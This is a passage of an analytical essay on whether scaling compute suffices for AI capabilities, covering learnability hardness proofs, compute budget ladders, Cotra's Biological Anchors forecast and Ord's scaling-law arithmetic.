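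The result about gradients also applies only to averages over many examples. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on one example at a time can in principle imitate any efficient learning method, but someone has to build the right method into the starting network first.

### Why training often works anyway

The hardness results rule out an efficient method that works on every case of a problem, but they don't establish how hard a particular case is. For example, the logic problem SAT is to assign true or false to each of many variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied. SAT is NP-complete in general, but a fast method solves every case in which no condition mentions more than two variables.

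Developers can also change the problem the network has to learn. If the examples for parity show the running result after each bit, every step depends on the previous result and one new bit, so the network only has to learn a tiny table and where to find its two inputs. Noam Wies and colleagues showed in 2022 that such intermediate steps make parity learnable. Much human writing also contains intermediate steps, such as worked solutions and arguments. A larger network can help too. Roi Livni and colleagues found in 2014 that when they trained networks to copy another network's outputs, those larger than the original learned far more easily than one of the same size.

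According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits that people expected if P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. This is what we would expect if useful tasks have structure that training can exploit and ciphers don't. But this only describes past results, and no theory yet lets developers predict whether a new task has such structure.

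### The claim that nobody can learn human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that human-like cognition is intractable to learn from examples. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw error-free examples of situations and what people do in them from a probability distribution D. She may use any learning method, present or future, and a program that does the job is guaranteed to exist. She has K bits of memory for her program and can buy more.

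Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, has a very low pass mark. Write B for the set of possible behaviours and Bₛ for those that a person might show in situation s. She must find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the length of the description of a situation. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and A has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If the margin is 1/n² and n = 1,000, an advantage of one in a million is enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, and its probability of success can also shrink, but no faster than a power of 1/n.

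Their theorem is that no efficient method can do this. The proof runs:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver sees random strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin. The solver must say which.
2. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
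3. Suppose an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning. Give it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were behaviours.
4. Run M many times and test the programs it finds on fresh examples. If the best one clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does.
5. M would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out. So M can't exist.

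Like most results of this kind, it depends on the widely believed but unproven assumption that no efficient program, even one that makes random choices, can solve NP-complete problems.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that since Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer, the problem real engineers face must be at least as hard as hers. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", which look human in loose tests but behave unlike people in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind from separately learned parts, because an efficient way of assembling the parts would be an efficient way of learning the whole.

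### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, disputes the third step because D changes meaning there. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's labelled strings. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

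The appendix to the original paper requires M to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but Guerzhoy objects that the theorem is then about learning arbitrary functions from examples. Researchers have known since Valiant's work that some efficient programs are impossible to learn efficiently. The theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them.

Guerzhoy tests the argument by replacing "human behaviour" with something else. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same reasoning would show that no computer can learn to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Neural networks have done that well since 2012. One could object that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns growth with n. That objection doesn't apply to Guerzhoy's other example, telling whether a picture's average brightness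 is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy to learn for pictures of any size, but the proof would make it intractable too.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as written. There is also some direct evidence that human behaviour isn't among the worst cases. People choose the next token whenever they write, and at 3.7 bits per token a model typically gives the actual token a probability of about 1 in 13, compared with 1 in 50,000 for a blind guess from 50,000 tokens. Scheibner and colleagues found that predictions keep getting better as the preceding text gets longer, so the advantage doesn't vanish as the situation grows. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly say that internet text is a poor sample of all human behaviour, but their theorem was supposed to rule out even a tiny advantage over chance.

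Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. They would have to define human-like behaviour precisely enough to prove theorems about it, which nobody has done. They would also have to account for inductive bias, since a learner whose assumptions happen to suit human behaviour could succeed where a blind search fails. The most promising repair starts from the fact that people can follow instructions. If a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, then human behaviour includes the output of algorithms that can't be learned, such as ciphers.

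Guerzhoy doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They mostly follow known ones, which may appear in the training data as computer code. If the data also included the steps people write out on paper, the algorithms would be easier to learn. Without those steps, the problem would be artificial. A network couldn't predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random key, but neither could another person, so failing at this doesn't show that the network is less capable than a human.

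He doesn't claim the opposite theorem, that human behaviour is efficiently learnable. Nobody has proved that, or that good inductive biases for it will ever be found.

### Later contributions

Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original theorem. In a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest repeated their claims that AI systems are decoys and that learning human cognition is intractable. Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed* refers to that article.

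In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy sorts doubts about language models by the obstacle they propose. Human-level language might be impossible for any computer, or possible only with infeasible computation. It might be beyond what these networks can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. Or a suitable network might exist that training can't find from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments come down to this last claim, even when they sound stronger. One example is LeCun's view that language models lack a model of the world. Large enough networks can represent such a model, so the question is whether they can learn it from text. On this account, most of the serious disagreement is about whether scale is sufficient by training, rather than in principle.

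Guerzhoy also argues that people who consider it intractable to produce human-level language may be assuming too much. Physical processes on Earth produced people who speak. If no physical process could do that efficiently, then either P = NP, contrary to the usual view, or something exponentially unlikely happened here, perhaps because anyone able to ask about it must live on a planet where it happened. He thinks it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such a coincidence.

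His argument leaves out a third possibility, that a search on evolution's scale could be quite likely to succeed but still require more computation than any laboratory could buy. Evolution only had to find one kind of brain, of one finite size, and it had billions of years and a planet full of organisms.

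## Compute and parameter budgets that give the claim content

By the best-known estimate, animal brains performed about 10⁴¹ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total over the evolution that led to humans. Performing a billionth of that number would take all the electricity the world generates in a year. Scale could therefore be sufficient for intelligence at 10⁴¹ FLOP but not at any budget a laboratory will ever have, so the claim that scale is sufficient has little content unless its supporters specify a budget.

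### What to fix before the test

Training compute is only one part of a budget. If a company claims that scale is sufficient for repairing software, an experiment can refute that claim only if the company specifies seven things before training starts.

| What to fix | Example | What can happen if the company leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| Task and reliability | Repair 80 per cent of newly reported software faults | Supporters count partial successes and critics count any failure |
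| Training method | A transformer that learns to predict text, then practises programming by trial and reward | Supporters credit scale with a new invention |
| Parameters | At most 5 trillion | The network has room for a larger table of answers |
| Data | At most 50 trillion tokens, all written before anyone reported the faults | The model finds the repairs in its training text |
| Training compute | At most 10²⁸ FLOP, experiments included | Supporters answer every failure by asking for a larger run |
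| Compute at use | At most 10¹⁸ FLOP per fault | The model tries repairs at random until one works |
| Refuting result | 70 or fewer repairs out of 100 | Nobody has to admit that the claim was false |

The claim is refuted only if the model repairs 70 or fewer of 100 faults, a threshold that allows for bad luck. A model that can repair 80 per cent of faults would score that low in only about one test in ninety. A score of 76 would be inconclusive, and the company would have to test more faults.

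A network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. With 5 trillion parameters, 10¹⁸ FLOP is enough for about 100,000 tokens on each fault, which is about the length of a novel. Without the compute limit, the company could run something close to Levin's search, which tries programs until one passes.

A budget that covers only the final training run understates the compute used, because developers run many experiments before they commit to a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher named You says that companies are spending a lot of compute on finding out which training recipes work best.

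Supporters who name no budget can answer any failure by proposing a larger model, so no experiment could count against their claim. Each answer may still be reasonable, since larger models have often succeeded where smaller ones failed.

Sceptics who say that no amount of text will teach a model to plan are easier to refute, because a single model that plans would prove them wrong. But they could still decide afterwards that it wasn't real planning, so they too need to define the task beforehand.

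### A ladder of compute budgets

If a supporter keeps asking for ten times more compute, the demand will eventually exceed the available electricity and, much later, the physical resources of the universe. The following budgets show how soon it would reach each limit.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Existing hardware could do more. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10¹² operations per joule of electricity, counting the power for cooling and networking, so a one-gigawatt data centre can perform about 10²¹ operations a second. The largest data centres are now approaching that size. Running at full speed for 100 days, a one-gigawatt data centre would perform nearly 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 17 times Grok 4's total, though real training doesn't reach full speed.

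In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. At today's efficiency, such a run would occupy 23 one-gigawatt data centres for 100 days. Epoch AI expected power supply to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next.

The projection still looks achievable. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029.

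There are reasons to expect slower growth, though. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a training run that grows fivefold a year would double its share of that supply every year. Developers have some room to do this, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute for all its work at the end of 2025. But about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if training times stop rising.

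At fivefold growth per year, the largest training run should have passed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, but Epoch AI's largest published estimate is still the one for Grok 4. Developers may be keeping larger runs secret, or the trend may have slowed.

The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 × 10²⁰ joules. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, that is enough for about 10³² FLOP. Chips ten times as efficient would raise this only to 10³³.

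Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that evolution involved about 10⁴¹ FLOP of computation. Running that much computation at today's hardware efficiency would take all the world's electricity for a billion years.

In 2002 the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with one joule of energy to about 6 × 10³³ elementary operations a second, and Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy in the observable universe over its whole age. Each operation changes a single bit, and a FLOP takes many of them. Even 10¹²⁰ operations are too few to try every 400-bit program once, so a blind search of that size couldn't find the 800-bit program for the school method of multiplication.

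A compute budget also implies a budget for parameters and data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of compute, language models predicted text best when they trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so at that ratio a model with N parameters needs about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP.

| Budget | FLOP | Tenfold steps above Grok 4 | Parameters | Tokens |
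|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| Projection for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 2.6 | 41 trillion | 820 trillion |
| A year of world electricity | 10³² | 5.3 | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 14.3 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| The universe | 10¹²⁰ | 93.3 | 9 × 10⁵⁸ | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |

The last two columns are calculated from the 20-token rule and don't describe real models, whose makers may choose other proportions. Under that rule, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 27 times LeCun's estimate of all the public text on the internet. Developers could add images, video, text written by other models, or practice at tasks with rewards. Each of these changes the data or the training method, so anyone making a claim about that budget has to specify which of them it allows.

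### Cotra's forecast and its critics

Cotra wrote her 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. She wanted to forecast when developers would be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. As Epoch AI explains, her method treats compute as the main bottleneck:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra used six comparisons with biology and gave each a weight.
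2. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much compute the best-funded developer could buy each year, from the price of computation and the willingness to spend.
4. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable amount is at least the required amount.

For the evolution estimate, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, nearly all of them nematode worms, and that each one's nervous system performed about 10⁴ operations a second. Over a billion years, or some 10¹⁶ seconds, they would perform about 10⁴¹ operations. Other comparisons assume a network the size of a human brain and estimate how many examples it would need to learn tasks that take a person seconds or years.

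Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarizes her result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. She assigned a 10 per cent probability to all six comparisons being too low.

This claim has much more content than the slogan because it specifies a method, an amount of compute and a date. It defines the task less precisely, since people could argue for years about whether an AI system was transformative. Because the claim is probabilistic, no single outcome could strictly refute it, though a failed run of 10⁴¹ FLOP would have been surprising.

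Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. He thinks we know almost nothing about how the requirement depends on knowledge, and that we can't learn it by comparison with biology. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but we can't use that figure to predict when AI will arrive.

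He also tested Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. From 2006 to 2021, that would make algorithms about 50 times more efficient, so researchers using only 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 system with 50 times as much compute. But in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with more than a few layers. This is a good objection to treating every new idea as a way to get the same results with less compute, because some ideas make possible what no practical amount of compute could have done before.

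Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the report in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it, but uses the method to set bounds on the date rather than to predict it. He argues that if even a wasteful method would succeed with 10⁴¹ FLOP, then AI should arrive by the time anyone can afford that much compute, and probably sooner, because somebody will find a method that needs less.

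Yudkowsky's objection is weaker against this version, since he too expects methods that need less compute. But 10⁴¹ may not be a safe upper bound. It includes only the computation in animals' brains, and anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment. The estimate is uncertain too. Ahuja and Schmidt revised it in 2023 to an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and found some of the ranges for its inputs arbitrary.

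Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast's record in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He relied on John Crox's comparison of Cotra's assumptions, and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson, with data from Epoch AI. Both forecasters predicted spending and the price of computation quite well, but they greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected it to make each FLOP about 30 per cent more useful every year, and it made each FLOP about three times as useful every year.

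Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result fell 44-fold in seven years, but she assumed a slower rate. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier is an easy task.

The mistake mattered because effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, compounds. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Alexander estimates that it must grow by about twelve powers of ten, which would take about 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. With the corrected figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

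Alexander concludes that Cotra's approach mostly worked and that one bad parameter made its answer wrong. He points out that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. But the bad parameter describes the method rather than the scale, so Yudkowsky was right about where the weakness was. It is also too early to judge the forecast, because there is no agreement that transformative AI exists yet, and the corrected model may have other errors that haven't shown up.

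### Extrapolating the error

Cotra needed biology because a scaling law predicts a model's error, not its abilities. Researchers commonly write such a law as

error = floor + a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute and a and b are fitted numbers. The floor is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. However large the model, it can't be certain what name a novelist will give to the next character. The rest is the reducible error, and b sets how fast it shrinks.

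To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply C by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.05, the factor is 2²⁰, or about a million. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this calculation in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), using the exponent from OpenAI's first scaling-law paper. That law has no error floor, so he treats the whole error as reducible and halves it from 6 to 3.

Halving the error would take a million times Grok 4's compute, or 5 × 10³² FLOP, which would use about five years of the world's electricity. Halving it again would take 5 × 10³⁸ FLOP. Ord told 80,000 Hours that developers had already achieved one millionfold increase, and that if they ever managed the next, the halving after it would probably be "game over".

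The result depends heavily on the floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor of 1.69, and their exponents for parameters and data combine to give b of about 0.15, so halving the reducible error takes about 100 times the compute instead of a million. Most of the remaining error is the floor, however, so the total error doesn't fall any faster. A model with a total error of 2.0 would have only 0.31 of reducible error, and 100 times the compute would lower the total to about 1.85.

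| Budget | Reducible error left, b = 0.05 and no floor | Reducible error left, b = 0.15 with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Projection for 2030 | 74% | 41% |
| A year of world electricity | 54% | 16% |
| Evolution | 19% | 0.7% |

The power law without a floor on error must eventually fail, because it predicts that enough compute would make text perfectly predictable. Ord notes that the curve Hoffmann and colleagues plotted isn't a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and takes this to mean that scaling is even worse than a power law. A floor would also produce this bend, because total error would level off while the model kept learning nearly everything there was to learn.

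Nobody knows how high the floor on prediction error is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, lists this among the weaknesses of using prediction error to track progress, according to Mint's *Explained*. He expects visible progress to slow as models approach the floor, and expects each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence.

### Whether small drops in error bring large gains

The usual reply to Ord is that a small drop in error can greatly improve what a model can do, and he accepts much of this. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. With b at 0.05, each step lowers the error by only about a fifth, yet both produced obvious improvements. Ord also thinks a model's value could grow much faster than its accuracy, which would explain why companies kept spending.

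OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki published in November 2026, gives evidence for the reply. It reports the prediction error of OpenAI's models, measured as log-perplexity (the same thing as loss), on a fixed set of computer code held out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki reports new abilities in cybersecurity below 0.8.

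If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 40 per cent and the model at 0.76 gave it 47 per cent. On Pachocki's account, only a few points of probability separate a model that can reason through a problem step by step from one that does new mathematics.

Results from 2025 support Ord's pessimism more. According to Transformer, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessors didn't find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. One explanation is that xAI had worse algorithms than its rivals and the model's size couldn't make up for this.

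Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's error figures, leaving out an internal model. The error fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Neither rate fits a simple scaling law. If compute grew fivefold a year and b were 0.05, an error of 0.91 would fall by about 0.07 in the first year. The error actually fell at a third of that rate before February 2026 and at more than twice that rate afterwards. The comparison is rough, since the exponent b comes from other text and OpenAI's runs may not have followed the industry's trend. But it suggests that something besides the amount of compute was changing.

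Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures to support his view that training on ever more text prediction still improves models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a newsletter post, reports but doubts Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. It mentions two possible causes of such an artefact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the held-out sample is small.

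The later models' abilities are harder to dismiss as an artefact, since solving an open problem doesn't depend on how anyone counts tokens. So the 2026 evidence goes against the view that further gains in prediction would bring little of value. It doesn't refute Ord's arithmetic, which concerns the resources each improvement requires, and OpenAI hasn't published those figures.

### What changed besides scale

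OpenAI's figures plot error against date rather than training compute, so nobody outside the company can use them to work out how much of the 2026 fall in error came from larger runs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation. OpenAI therefore doesn't credit scale alone, because research changes the method.

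Ord uses an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. So a 2026 model differs from a 2023 model of the same size. If it passes an exam that the older model failed, scale and method may both have contributed.

Developers now also apply reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to models that have already learned to predict text. Pachocki thinks this draws out abilities that the model acquired earlier. But between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the prediction error of OpenAI's models barely fell, while the models became much more capable. The newsletter post concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later training and from reasoning models.

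Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so they use far more compute on each question. Mint reports that Pachocki acknowledges this greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its prediction error at all. Ord describes a chart for OpenAI's o1 in which accuracy on school mathematics problems rises steadily each time the compute at use is multiplied. A company could therefore raise a finished model's score without adding parameters or training compute, so the budget has to limit compute at use. Tools have a similar effect, since a model that can run a program may get a long sum right even if it can't do the addition itself.

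Epoch AI's index of model abilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Larger training runs do not explain all of that rise.

Researchers could separate these causes if they knew how much compute each model had used, but the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 haven't published it. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. These estimates are reasonable for counting large models, but they can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because they are based on those scores.

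The same secrecy affects forecasts that look precise. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate the chance that someone will train a model using 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, but a developer may pass that threshold without disclosing it.

A developer could run a cleaner test by training models of several sizes with the same method and data mixture, then giving them the same exam with the same limits on reasoning and tools. Comparisons between companies have started. Microsoft measured one of its models on OpenAI's held-out code, tokenized the same way, and got 0.819. Such figures would be much more useful if they were reported with the training compute.

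### Where to draw the line

Philosophers and computer scientists who write about lookup tables tend to judge claims about scale by how fast the required resources grow. Aaronson and Shieber consider a claim interesting once it rules out resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Ord would want a stricter limit, because he calculates that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy (1 divided by the error), which is polynomial but still impractical. A growth rate also leaves out the starting size, and the compute a builder needs depends on both.

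Epoch AI sets the compute budget at what power stations and chip factories could supply by 2030. Amodei sets a period of ten years and leaves the amount of compute to the market. Cotra accepts much larger budgets as long as each has a probability and a date. Yudkowsky would say that these numbers mean little until somebody knows which method will use the compute.

The limit that interests economists may come earlier, when a larger model no longer pays for itself. A contributor to *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026) considers the simplest case: if a task that takes a person twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, a model that can do it is worth at most twice the compute. The contributor thinks this is too simple. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* suggests one reason: a single answer costing $100,000 to compute might solve a research problem that no number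 of $100 answers would.

Pachocki's forecast has a different gap, because it gives a level of error but no task. He expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's error reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. If a model reaches 0.69 and does something remarkable, his forecast will look right, and if it does nothing obvious, he can say that nobody tested for the right ability.

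A claim that scale is sufficient needs to specify a task and a compute budget, and the budget should be achievable. For example, the forecast that a model trained with at most 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will repair 80 per cent of new software faults by 2030 has content, whether or not it proves correct. A forecast for 10³² FLOP also has content, but nobody could test it without much better chips or a much larger electricity supply. A claim about 10⁴¹ FLOP is still true or false, but it is no more useful to an investor than Block's lookup table.
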